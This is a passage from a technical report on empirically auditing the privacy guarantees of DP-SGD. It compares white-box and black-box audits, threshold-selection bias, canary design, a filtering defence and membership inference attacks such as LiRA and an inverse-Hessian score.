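To estimate epsilon for the whole run, Nasr and colleagues find the amount of Gaussian noise that would explain the leak they measured in one step. They then use a privacy accountant to calculate epsilon for a full run with that much noise. The effect of random sampling also comes from the accountant.

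If the auditor recovers the true noise level exactly, the estimate for the run equals the theoretical epsilon by construction. An estimate of 7.09 against a theoretical 8 therefore shows that clipping and noise behave almost exactly as the proof assumes at a typical step. It is also good evidence about the transcript, because the leaks from separate steps combine as the accountant calculates. But unlike the black-box auditor, the white-box auditor never tried to tell complete runs apart.

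*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* calls an audit end-to-end if it leaves the algorithm unmodified and only observes the outputs on chosen inputs, and efficient if it needs only a few runs, typically one or two. The step-by-step audit is efficient but not end-to-end, since the auditor inserts gradients and changes how often the canary appears. The black-box audit is end-to-end, but it uses 2,000 models, so it isn't efficient.

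### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

An auditor who tries every threshold and reports the highest epsilon tends to pick a threshold where chance produced unusually few errors. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the resulting limit on epsilon is too high.

One simulation drew scores from two Gaussians a known distance μ apart and ran 10,000 audits in each setting. A 95% lower limit should exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. When μ was 2, the lower limit from the best-threshold method exceeded the true value in 8.9% of audits with 1,000 scores from each Gaussian, and in 19.4% with 10,000. With 100 scores from each, the rate stayed below 5%.

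Several papers justified picking the best threshold on the grounds that every threshold gives the same μ under the Gaussian conversion. This is true of the exact distributions, but a finite set of scores is noisy, so the best threshold looks best partly by chance.

Dorseuil and colleagues compare several valid alternatives:

- **Holdout.** The auditor chooses the threshold on some of the scores and counts errors on the rest.
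- **Union bound.** The auditor fixes a list of thresholds in advance and demands more confidence at each one, so that all the limits hold together.
- **DKW inequality.** The auditor adds the same margin to the error rates at every threshold. With 1,000 scores on each side, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, which would reduce the direct conversion's ceiling from 5.6 to 3.1.
- **K-fold.** The auditor splits the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on one part and calculates a limit from the other four at 99% confidence. After doing this for each part, the auditor reports the highest of the five limits, which is valid at 95%.

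They recommend K-fold as a reasonable default and insist that the auditor choose the method before seeing the scores. An auditor who chooses afterward could report the best of several valid limits, which would again be selection.

They then repeated earlier audits and recalculated the results. The corrected values below come from whichever valid method gave the highest average.

| Repeated audit | Auditor observes | Theoretical epsilon | Best threshold, uncorrected | Corrected | Reduction |
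|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer only | Final loss | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 74% |
| | | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 | 12% |
| Cebere and colleagues | Final weights | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 32% |
| | | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 | 7% |
| Steinke and colleagues, one run | Transcript | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 34% |
| | | 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 13% |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Transcript, step by step | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 93% |
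| | | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 | 21% |

In the one-run audit, the auditor chooses a number of guesses instead of a threshold, and the same bias arises from choosing it afterwards.

The correction does not consistently favour either kind of access. The step-by-step white-box audit loses the most at a theoretical epsilon of 1, probably because each step's signal is weak there. In the 2,500-step setting described earlier, the step's μ would be about 0.07, less than the 0.1 subtracted for sampling error. At a theoretical epsilon of 8, the corrected estimate from the final weights is higher than the one from the step-by-step transcript audit, although a transcript always contains at least as much information as the final model. The two audits used different datasets, networks and numbers of scores, so their results cannot be used to rank the two kinds of access.

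Part of each reduction comes from excess caution. In the simulations at 95% confidence, the valid methods' estimates exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. The correction also does not always lower a result. Jagielski and colleagues had already chosen their threshold on separate models, and switching their audit to K-fold raised its estimates by 16% to 40%. Dorseuil and colleagues leave Bayesian intervals to future work, so there is no corrected estimate to compare with the published 7.09.

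### Estimating a Rényi divergence instead

Kim and colleagues use a small neural network, rather than a threshold, to estimate the Rényi divergence between the final losses of models trained with and without the canary. They train the network on these losses to find a function of the loss that makes a certain formula as large as possible. The formula's maximum over all functions equals the divergence.

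For CIFAR-10 at order 2, where a μ of 1 corresponds to a divergence of 1, they compared their estimates with those of Annamalai and De Cristofaro's method, converted to the same scale:

| Theoretical limit | Neural estimate | Earlier black-box method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 6.61 |

The neural method does much better when the theoretical limit is low, but its estimates level off at higher limits. The divergence then depends heavily on rare losses, which may not occur among 500 models on each side.

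The tabulated values appear to be point estimates, whereas the earlier method subtracts a margin for sampling error, so omitting that margin may account for part of the improvement. In one test on 100 handwritten digits, the neural estimate was 1.51, above the theoretical limit of 1. Kim and colleagues also prove a general lower limit for a related estimator. At 95% confidence, this limit is the estimate minus 3.0 at order 2 and minus 12.0 at order 1.25. Subtracting those amounts from their main results would leave none of them above zero.

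These estimates also cannot be converted into a lower limit on epsilon, because a large Rényi divergence does not imply a large epsilon, even though a small divergence guarantees a small epsilon at a given delta. For example, an algorithm that publishes a record with probability 10⁻⁵ and otherwise outputs nothing has an infinite Rényi divergence, yet it satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of 0 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Kim and colleagues give a formula for certifying violations of a claimed epsilon, but it relies on a large divergence implying a large epsilon.

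### Adding an example or replacing one

An audit that replaces an example must use a theoretical epsilon for replacement. Suppose the gradients of the canary and its replacement both have length C but point in opposite directions. Swapping them moves the summed gradient by 2C, twice as far as adding or removing the canary would. If the example enters every batch, μ doubles too. In the earlier run of 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 10, μ rises from 1 to 2 and epsilon from 4.4 to 10.

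Epsilon more than doubles in this example because delta stays at 10⁻⁵. The general rule for converting an add-or-remove guarantee to a replacement guarantee doubles epsilon but also multiplies delta by 1 + e^ε, about 80 here. Pradhan and colleagues confirmed with a numerical accountant that, at a fixed delta, the replacement epsilon can be more than twice the add-or-remove epsilon, especially with high sampling rates and little noise.

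In one set of audits, they trained the last layer of an image classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images and replaced one image with another crafted to have a nearly opposite gradient. At high sampling rates, estimates from the final model's outputs alone exceeded the add-or-remove epsilon but not the replacement epsilon. A reader who compared these estimates with the add-or-remove value, which most software libraries report, might suspect an error in the code or conclude that black-box audits are tighter than they are. When they trained a network from scratch on shopping records, estimates from crafted inputs stayed below both epsilons, while those from gradient canaries still came close to the replacement epsilon.

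### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An auditor can isolate the effect of access by calculating both scores on the same training runs. The auditor trains equal numbers of models with and without one input canary, which enters batches at the normal sampling rate. During each run, the auditor adds the canary's gradient score to a running total after every step, which avoids storing checkpoints, and records the canary's loss at the end. Each run gives one white-box score and one black-box score for the same canary, with the same theoretical epsilon and definition of neighbouring datasets.

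The auditor must also fix the interval, the confidence level and the rule for choosing a threshold before looking at either set of scores. Testing a gradient canary requires a separate set of runs because it changes what the auditor inserts.

The conversion is harder to make comparable. The summed gradient score is nearly Gaussian when the noise is heavy, but no theorem gives the distribution of a neural network's final loss. The same Gaussian formula may therefore fit one score better than the other. The auditor can report both conversions, or compare how often each score detects the canary at the same false positive rate.

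## Do weak final-model results show a weak attack or real privacy?

The 2023 black-box audit estimated epsilon at about 1.6, when the theoretical value was 8. Either the auditor missed information in the final model, or the model contained much less information than the theory allows. Later experiments support both explanations. Some auditors have come close to the theoretical limit by changing the starting weights or the canary, so a finished model can leak nearly that much. Others have used strong attacks on realistically trained models and still found little leakage.

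### Starting weights that expose the canary

Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained small convolutional networks on half of MNIST or half of CIFAR-10. The canary was a blank image, and the score was the final model's loss on it. They compared random starting weights with weights pre-trained without privacy. For MNIST, pre-training took five passes over the unused half of the data. For CIFAR-10, it took 300 passes over CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs, and then 100 over the unused half of CIFAR-10. All runs in an audit began from the same weights.

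For comparison, the last column of the table gives the estimate that a perfect attack would typically produce if the final loss revealed as much as the theory allows. This estimate assumes 100 models on each side, as used here, the Gaussian conversion, and a threshold midway between the two groups of scores.

| Theoretical epsilon | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pre-trained | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pre-trained | Perfect attack |
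|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 6.3 |

Annamalai and De Cristofaro reported results at the best threshold, which raises their figures somewhat, so they are only roughly comparable with the last column. Still, the pre-trained MNIST results are about as high as an audit with 100 models on each side could be expected to produce. The gap between 6.48 and 10 is therefore mostly sampling error and is little evidence of privacy. At theoretical epsilons of 1 and 2, the audit had too few models to detect even a complete leak. On CIFAR-10 at a theoretical epsilon of 10, sampling error explains only part of the gap.

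Pre-training works by shrinking the other examples' gradients. From a random start on MNIST, the clipped gradients had an average length of 1.00 at the first step. The clipping norm was also 1, so almost every gradient was as large as clipping allowed. After five passes of pre-training, the average was 0.51.

In these audits every batch contained every example, so the gradients of the ordinary examples were identical in all runs at the first step. The noise then gave each run slightly different weights, and these gradients began to differ too. Summed over up to 30,000 examples, those differences can change the loss on the blank image by more than the canary does. If the ordinary gradients are small, more of the variation in that loss comes from the canary and the noise.

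Results on smaller datasets fit this explanation. With only 100 training images, the estimates at a theoretical epsilon of 10 were 7.41 for MNIST and 7.01 for CIFAR-10. Larger datasets give lower estimates, and the more likely cause is the greater number of ordinary gradients. Annamalai and De Cristofaro suggest that the cause is more noise, but they scaled the learning rate so that each example had the same influence at every dataset size, which also kept the noise in the weights the same.

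They also found lower estimates with a clipping norm of 10 than with 0.1 or 1. The noise grows in proportion to the clipping norm, but an input canary's gradient may be much shorter than the new limit. In that case, the noise hides the canary better than the proof assumes, and a better score would not raise the estimate enough to make up the difference.

The audit used the same score for both kinds of starting weights, but pre-training changed the training run. The higher estimate therefore shows that leakage can come close to the theoretical limit under conditions that the guarantee covers and that are common, since many developers fine-tune a public model on private data. It does not show that the randomly initialized models leaked more than the audit had found.

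### Training only the last layer

In another experiment, Annamalai and De Cristofaro took a 28-layer Wide ResNet that others had trained on public images and used DP-SGD to train only its last layer on CIFAR-10, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. The canary was an image built along the direction in which the training data vary least. They trained 500 models with the canary and 500 without it.

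Their results section gives 9.19 for a random last layer and 9.33 for a pre-trained one, at a theoretical epsilon of 10. Their introduction gives 7.69 and 8.30 for what appears to be the same comparison. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 9.14 before correction, which is closer to the higher pair, and 8.06 after. A perfect attack with 500 models on each side would typically return about 8.3, so these final models seem to have leaked nearly as much as the theoretical bound allows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* lists only one earlier tight audit of unmodified DP-SGD, by Feng and Tramèr, which also used logistic regression.

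Both experiments used the whole dataset at every step, which limits how far their results apply to ordinary training. With a sampling rate of 1, a linear loss leaks as much through the final model as through the transcript, so there was no reason to expect a gap. Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose this setting because sampling complicates the conversion to epsilon and means an audit needs more models. They leave open whether a black-box audit can be tight when DP-SGD samples its batches and the data and loss are realistic.

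### A crafted gradient read from the final weights

Cebere and colleagues tested what happens when the canary is absent from most steps. They inserted a Dirac canary and measured how far the one weight it targets had moved by the end of training. They audited a convolutional network with about 62,000 weights and a residual network with 11 million, both trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and a noise multiplier of 4. Each audit used 5,000 models.

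The canary entered every step, every 5th step or every 25th step. Training ran for 250, 1,250 and 6,250 steps respectively, so the canary always entered 250 times. The auditor knew which steps included the canary, so random sampling gave no protection. The theoretical epsilon at the end of training is about 24 in all three cases, because the extra steps don't include the canary.

The estimate from the final weights matched the theoretical value on both networks when the canary entered every step. It fell short when the canary entered every 5th step, and further short at every 25th. The usual black-box score, the final loss on a mislabelled image, gave much lower estimates throughout. Low loss-based results therefore don't establish the limit of what an attacker can learn from the final weights. But Cebere and colleagues changed the canary as well as the score, and an attacker who can only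 submit images may have no way to produce the gradient they used as a canary.

A short calculation shows how large a drop to expect from noise alone. Suppose that the ordinary gradients do not react to the canary at all. If it enters every k-th step, it moves its weight by 250 units in total, while noise from all 250k steps accumulates in the same weight:

μ = 250 / (4 · √(250k)) ≈ 3.95 / √k

This gives an epsilon of about 24 when k is 1, 8.6 when k is 5 and 3.3 when k is 25, so epsilon would fall sharply even with the best possible attack. An attacker could do better only if ordinary gradients carried the canary's effect forward, as in the non-convex constructions described earlier. Standard accounting has to allow for such gradients. Cebere and colleagues found no sign that real training data produce them, but did not prove that they can't.

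### Final models measured against the linear formula

The most direct evidence for real privacy comes from Steinke and colleagues, who audited final models and compared the results with their linear formula. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, 512 with the canary and 512 without. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on PersonaChat, a collection of short conversations, 128 times with the canary and 128 times without. The last column gives test accuracy for the image models and perplexity for the language models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

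| Model | Batch size | Theoretical epsilon | Linear formula | Empirical epsilon | Accuracy or perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 78.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 24.8 |

The theoretical epsilon for Gemma 2 more than triples as the batches shrink, but the empirical epsilon barely changes. If the attack were weak in that it detected only a fixed fraction of the leakage the theory permits, its estimates should have risen too. The linear formula predicts the flat pattern, and this match supports the view that small batches add little leakage to a final model.

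This argument has a gap because the attacks measure the canary's accumulated effect on the model. If training had stored a record of individual steps in the weights, the attacks would probably have missed it and still given flat results.

The linear formula permits values of 6 or 7, but it does not explain why the estimates are near 2. Sampling error accounts for some of the difference, especially for Gemma 2. With 128 models on each side, an attack that reached the formula's limit would typically produce an estimate of about 3.4. With 512 on each side, as for CIFAR-10, the estimate would be about 5, so sampling error alone does not explain the measured 1.7.

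The Gemma 2 attack also had an obvious weakness. Steinke and colleagues used tokens (words or pieces of words) that never occur in PersonaChat as canaries and measured how far each token's entry in the model's embedding table had moved, which makes this a hidden-state audit. Each entry receives only part of its canary's gradient, and the auditor ignored the rest. Steinke and colleagues left designing the best canary for a language model to later work.

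### When images beat crafted gradients

Gradient canaries usually give higher estimates than input canaries when the auditor has the training transcript. Steinke and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10 when the auditor had only the final model. They inserted a Dirac gradient canary at randomly sampled steps and scored it by its inner product with the final weights. When the rest of the batch contained ordinary training images, the estimates were far below those from the linear formula. Input canaries, which were mislabelled images scored by their final loss, gave higher estimates.

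They then simulated the gradient attack with all the other gradients set to zero. The estimate now followed the linear formula closely, except in very short runs. The simulation took little enough compute to repeat 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 without, so smaller sampling error explains some of the improvement. The rest must come from removing the ordinary gradients. Input canaries also did better when the other training images were blank.

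Cebere and colleagues also used Dirac canaries and real images but got tight results, in a case where the canary entered all 250 steps. Steinke and colleagues used sampling rates of 0.01 and 0.08 and runs of up to thousands of steps. Over a long run, ordinary gradients have more steps in which to push a displaced weight back or move it differently from run to run. Those later movements do not affect an auditor who has the transcript.

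Steinke and colleagues explain the reversal more simply by noting that the loss score never relied on the intermediate models, so hiding them does not weaken it. This does not explain why the gradient score falls below the linear formula, which the ordinary gradients explain better.

### A filter that removes the canary

Modi and colleagues changed the training algorithm instead of the attack. They added a filter to DP-SGD that discards suspicious examples:

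1. Whenever an example enters a batch, compute a score from that example and the current model. The main score is the size of the largest coordinate of the example's gradient.
2. After each pass over the data, find the five highest-scoring examples in every class and set their gradients to zero for the rest of training.
3. Otherwise clip, add noise and update the model as usual.

Over 100 passes, the filter discards 8.3% of MNIST or 10% of CIFAR-10.

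The proved limit stays the same because neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering. Suppose two runs have produced the same models so far and only one includes the canary. Ordinary examples then have the same scores in both. If the canary is among the top five in its class, one run discards the canary and four ordinary examples, while the other discards the same four and a fifth. The remaining datasets differ only by that fifth example. If the canary is not in the top five, it remains the only difference. The usual step-by-step accounting therefore still applies.

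If the scoring rule used, say, the average gradient of the whole dataset, the canary could change the other examples' scores, and the two runs might discard quite different sets of examples.

Modi and colleagues audited the final models with 200 runs on each side, at a theoretical epsilon of 10. The table compares the unfiltered baselines given earlier with the filtered results for the same convolutional networks.

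| Canary | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial image | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image along the direction of least variation | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. Modi and colleagues used the Gaussian conversion and the best threshold, which both tend to raise estimates, so an unusually strict calculation does not explain the estimates of zero. But an audit with 200 models on each side can still miss a modest leak. At a fixed threshold, it would often produce an estimate of zero for an attack whose true success corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.4.

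The filter did not lower every estimate. With a blank image as the canary, the estimate rose slightly for MNIST and for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a theoretical epsilon of 2. It also rose on the Purchase shopping records at a theoretical epsilon of 6, with a random vector as the canary. Modi and colleagues attribute these increases to sampling error, and the confidence intervals overlap for two of them. On Purchase at a theoretical epsilon of 10, the filter lowered test accuracy by more than four points.

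The filter was tested to see whether it merely hid the model's confidence, as some earlier defences do. One such defence, HAMP, scrambles the model's reported probabilities but leaves its predicted labels unchanged. An attack that uses only the labels detected 28.5% of mislabelled canaries in models defended by HAMP, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The same attack detected 0.95% in models trained with the filter and without differential privacy, so the filtered models had learned less about the canaries.

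### Where the leak can go

For these canaries, the low estimates are mostly what an effective attack should find. In one set of tests, the filter discarded a mislabelled canary after about six of the 100 passes. A theoretical epsilon of 10 corresponds to a μ of about 2. If the canary takes part in 6% of training, the part of the transcript it directly affects has a μ of about 2 × √0.06, or 0.49, which gives an epsilon of about 2. Under the linear approximation, the final model also contains the noise from the other 94 passes, so its μ is 2 × 0.06, or 0.12, and its epsilon is about 0.4.

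The theoretical epsilon stays at 10 partly because it must cover canaries that the filter never catches. It must also cover the canary's indirect effect on ordinary examples. When the filter discards the canary, an ordinary example that it would otherwise have discarded stays in training. At the next filtering step, that example may be discarded instead of another one. The canary can therefore cause a chain of ordinary examples to each get some extra training.

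An adversary with the transcript and the dataset could look for these examples, but an auditor who checks only the final loss on the canary would miss them. Modi and colleagues tested other examples and found none that the filter exposed as much as ordinary DP-SGD exposes a canary. This result is reassuring about any single example, but many small effects spread along a chain would be harder to detect.

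The filter also discards rare examples more often than common ones. Modi and colleagues showed this with coloured digits, where most of each class had one colour and a minority had the other. In an audit without the filter, a canary from the minority gave an estimate of 1.145 and one from the majority gave 0.043. A filter that targets memorable examples will therefore tend to remove minority examples, which makes the model less accurate on them.

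### Canaries built to defeat the filter

Modi and colleagues tried to optimise an image to escape the filter and still be detectable. For each candidate image, they simulated training, recorded when the filter discarded it, and adjusted its pixels to make it fit its wrong label under the starting model and to keep its gradient below the filter's cut-off. The best image from 50 rounds of adjustment lasted about 17 passes, nearly three times as long as before.

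The optimised image was also a worse canary than the original. The estimate fell from 2.453 to 1.962 without the filter, and from 0.65 to 0 with it. The first goal, making the image fit its label, probably worked against the audit, because such an image has a small gradient and so little influence on training. Modi and colleagues chose this goal because optimising the canary's final loss would have meant differentiating through the whole training run. Their failed attempt is therefore only weak evidence that no image can defeat the filter.

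Gradient canaries did defeat the filter. In one attack, the adversary inserted 500 copies of a Dirac canary, each just small enough to avoid the cut-off, and the estimate was 27.26 with and without the filter. In another, the adversary inserted 500 canaries of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 that pushed the same weight in the opposite direction. The two groups cancelled out, and the estimate without the filter was 4.43. With the filter, the estimate rose to 27.26, because the filter removed only the larger canaries and left nothing to cancel the smaller ones.

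These numbers cannot be compared with the theoretical epsilon of 10, which covers one example, not hundreds. The value 27.26 repeats because both attacks reached the audit's maximum, which the Gaussian conversion returns when an attack makes no errors on 200 models of each kind, with a separate 95% limit on each error rate. The equal estimates therefore do not show that the leaks were equal.

A single gradient canary might be enough to get close to the theoretical epsilon on the filtered algorithm, even though audits with images return zero. The main score detects one large coordinate, which makes a Dirac canary easy to catch. But a canary of length C spread evenly over p weights has only C/√p in each, so the filter would be unlikely to select it. In the white-box audits of 2023, evenly spread canaries worked almost as well as Dirac canaries, so an auditor with the transcript could probably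 succeed with one. Modi and colleagues did not test this.

### Reading a low black-box figure

The CIFAR-10 models of Steinke and colleagues show how the two explanations can both contribute to one result. With batches of 4,096, the theoretical epsilon is 8 and the linear formula gives 6.34. If the network behaves like a linear model in this respect, the first drop is real privacy from hiding the intermediate models. A perfect attack with 512 models on each side would then return about 5, so the next drop is sampling error. The audit found 1.7, and the remaining difference could have several causes:

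- The canary's gradient may have been shorter than the clipping norm.
- Ordinary gradients may have partly erased the canary's effect.
- The weights may contain information about the canary that the final loss does not reveal.

If the canary's gradient was short or its effect was erased, the canary had real protection in that run, although a different canary or different starting weights might remove that protection. The attack is weak in the strict sense only if the model contains information about the canary that the loss does not reveal. The published experiments do not measure how much each cause contributes.

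A low black-box figure is therefore best read as describing one canary under one set of training conditions. It is more informative if the auditor had enough models to detect a large leak, tried several canaries and used starting weights like those of the released model. A low result on networks trained from random weights gives little assurance to a developer who fine-tunes a public model, since pre-training can raise the estimate sharply. The low figure also no longer applies if the developer later publishes the intermediate checkpoints, because the auditor did not test them.

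## Do the final weights reveal more than the final loss?

In principle, an attack on the final weights can do at least as well as an attack on the final loss, but whether it can do better is disputed. Most of the dispute is in research on membership inference, which means working out whether an example was in a model's training data. In those papers, "white-box" usually means that the attacker has the final weights. This report calls an audit with that access a hidden-state audit. Their experiments used models trained without privacy noise.

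### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the best possible membership test needs only the loss. Training is random, so the same data can produce many different final models. They assume that the probability density of ending at weights w follows a Boltzmann distribution:

p(w) ∝ exp(−total training loss at w / τ)

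The number τ, called the temperature, sets how far training tends to stray from the lowest loss. The total loss is a sum over examples, so adding a canary with loss ℓ(w) multiplies the density by exp(−ℓ(w)/τ), apart from a constant that keeps the total probability at 1. The other examples' losses cancel from the likelihood ratio, which leaves

ln(density with canary / density without) = (c − ℓ(w)) / τ

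The constant c does not depend on w, so the best test is a threshold on the canary's loss, and also using gradients or individual weights would not improve it.

Roughly, c is the typical loss on the canary among models not trained on it. It differs between examples, because a model may have a low loss on an easy image without training on it. An attacker who tests many examples therefore must estimate c for each, usually by training reference models. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, trains some reference models with the example and some without, then fits a bell curve to the log-odds in each group. An auditor who repeats training with a single canary can skip this step, since c is the same in every run.

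### Why ordinary training breaks the assumption

In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024), Suri, Zhang and Evans reply that stochastic gradient descent does not produce a Boltzmann distribution. Its randomness comes from the choice of batches, and this noise has a particular shape. In outline, and ignoring weight decay, their derivation goes as follows:

1. Near a minimum w*, treat the average training loss as a quadratic bowl. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, gives its curvature in every direction.
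2. The noise from batch selection is stronger in steep directions. Its covariance is approximately proportional to H.
3. Steep directions also pull the weights back harder. At a small learning rate the two effects cancel, and the final weights scatter about equally in all directions. Under a Boltzmann distribution they would scatter further in flat directions.
4. The density therefore depends mainly on the distance from w to w*, which the loss alone does not determine.
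5. Adding the canary moves the minimum by about −H⁻¹g/N, where g is the canary's gradient at the final model. The best test compares the distances from w to the minimum with the canary and the minimum without it.

Let r be the gradient of the other examples' total loss, divided by N, and let β be the momentum, a setting that carries part of each update into the next. The resulting score is

ℓ(w)/(1 + β) − (1/η) · [ ‖H⁻¹g‖²/N + 2⟨H⁻¹r, H⁻¹g⟩ ]

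This is the inverse-Hessian attack. The first term in the brackets measures how strongly the canary pulls on the model, and the second measures whether it pulls in the same direction as the rest of the data. The loss has a positive sign, even though training on an example should lower its loss. Suri and colleagues argue informally that the bracketed terms also grow with the loss and outweigh it.

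The derivation assumes that the canary changes neither the Hessian nor the lowest achievable loss. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold for typical records in a large dataset but not for outliers. Auditors usually choose outliers as canaries, so the formula is least reliable for the records they usually test.

### What the inverse-Hessian attack gains

Suri and colleagues trained 128 models for each dataset, each on a random half of the data. The table shows the AUC and the share of training examples detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen example from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a detection rate of 0.1%.

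| Data and model | LiRA, AUC | Inverse-Hessian, AUC | LiRA, detected | Inverse-Hessian, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, two-layer network | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing images), two-layer network | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| MNIST, odd or even, logistic regression | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |

The gain on Purchase is large, particularly at the low false positive rate. But the attack did worse than LiRA on the odd-or-even task, which Suri and colleagues included because its squared loss was likely to fit their quadratic assumption. The theory therefore does not fully explain when the attack works.

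To compute r, the attack also needs every other training record, which LiRA does not have. On a smaller version of Purchase, its AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.733 with 90% of those records and to 0.577 with 20%. To test whether access to these records explained the gain, Suri and colleagues gave them to a loss-based attack that trains 100 reference models on the other records for each record it tests. That attack reached an AUC of 0.737, so access to the weights seems to help.

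The control leaves out the comparison closest to a privacy audit. Its reference models give only the distribution of the loss without the record, while an auditor of DP-SGD also trains models with the canary, on otherwise identical data, and so sees both distributions. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far their attack is from the best possible attack on the loss.

There is some evidence that the two kinds of score detect different records. At a false positive rate of 30%, LiRA and the inverse-Hessian attack each detected about 65% of the training records in a sample, but their results matched on only 44% of those records. The results of two independent attacks with those detection rates would match on about 54%.

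### What it costs

For the two-layer Purchase network, computing the Hessian took 43 minutes, and scoring each record then took 0.16 seconds. LiRA needed 192 minutes to train its reference models and 0.07 seconds to score each record. The inverse-Hessian attack is therefore faster on small networks, and it does not require the developer to set data aside for reference models.

The advantage disappears as networks grow, because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For the 11-million-weight residual network that Cebere and colleagues audited, the Hessian would take about 480 terabytes in single precision. An approximation that avoids storing the matrix was almost as accurate in the experiments, but it took 85 seconds per record, or about a day for 1,000 records.

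The attack also needs tuning. Some directions have almost no curvature, so inverting H would greatly magnify tiny errors. To prevent this, Suri and colleagues add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. On a four-layer network, their usual constant gave an AUC of 0.691, against 0.843 for LiRA. A larger constant raised the attack's AUC to 0.768, and the attack then detected more records than LiRA at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suri and colleagues leave open how to choose the constant before an audit.

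A later comparison gave mixed results. In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) trained a new last layer on a pre-trained vision model. With 128 CIFAR-10 images per class and a false positive rate of 1%, LiRA detected 12% of training images and the inverse-Hessian attack detected 2%. With 65,536 tissue images per class from PatchCamelyon, LiRA did no better than guessing, which would detect 1%, while the inverse-Hessian attack detected 4%. That result varied considerably between repetitions, and Bai and colleagues attribute the attack's unusual behaviour to its knowledge of the other training records.

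### Simpler scores from the weights

Another way to use the weights, which takes less compute, is to measure the length of an example's gradient at the final model. Training tends to shrink the gradients of the examples it uses, so a short gradient suggests that the example was in the training data. Researchers who tried this in 2021 found that it raised the AUC of both LiRA and a plain loss threshold, but did not improve detection at low false positive rates.

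*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on CIFAR-10. The attacker did not know the training settings or what share of the candidate images the model had trained on, and many candidates came from a different dataset. Gradient length had an AUC of 0.81 and LiRA 0.80. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, gradient length detected 0.11% of training images and LiRA 0.55%. Gradient length probably adds little because it depends largely on the probability the model gives the example's label, which also determines the loss. An auditor who uses the direct conversion needs success at low false positive rates to certify a large epsilon, so a higher AUC alone may not raise the certified epsilon.

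Golbari and colleagues also propose a score that uses the weights. In theory, the weights of certain networks that fit all their training data can be written as a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples. Their attack finds the weighted sum of gradients from a large pool of candidates that best reproduces the model's weights, then flags the candidates with large coefficients.

In the same test, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, this attack detected 2.76% of training images, five times as many as LiRA. When the attacker had all the missing information and could train accurate reference models, LiRA detected 5.28% and the new attack 1.48%. LiRA also detected more when only the training settings were unknown, 2.56% against 1.48%. On CIFAR-10, the new attack did better only when the candidates included images from another dataset, which made the reference models less accurate. A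 developer who audits their own DP-SGD code knows both the settings and the data, so the comparison with full information is the most relevant to them.

### A gradient at the final model is not an update

All of these scores use gradients computed after training, which give the direction in which the canary would move the finished model if training continued. The noisy updates in a transcript contain the canary's actual contributions during training.

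*Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who has every checkpoint and knows at which step the canary would have entered. Under its approximation, the likelihood ratio depends only on the update at that step. An attacker with only the final weights has neither that update nor the checkpoint before it, which is needed to compute the canary's gradient. Weak results for gradient norms are therefore not evidence against the gradient score used in white-box audits of DP-SGD.

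### How far the results carry over to DP-SGD

The noise in DP-SGD undermines the second step of the derivation by Suri and colleagues. DP-SGD adds equally strong noise in every direction, and in the large-batch audits described earlier this noise far exceeded the variation from batch selection. Suri and colleagues note that a method called Langevin dynamics, which also adds Gaussian noise to gradient steps, can produce a Boltzmann distribution. If every batch contained the whole dataset, clipping never shortened a gradient and the learning rate were small, DP-SGD would eventually approach one too, with temperature

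τ = ησ²C² / (2N)

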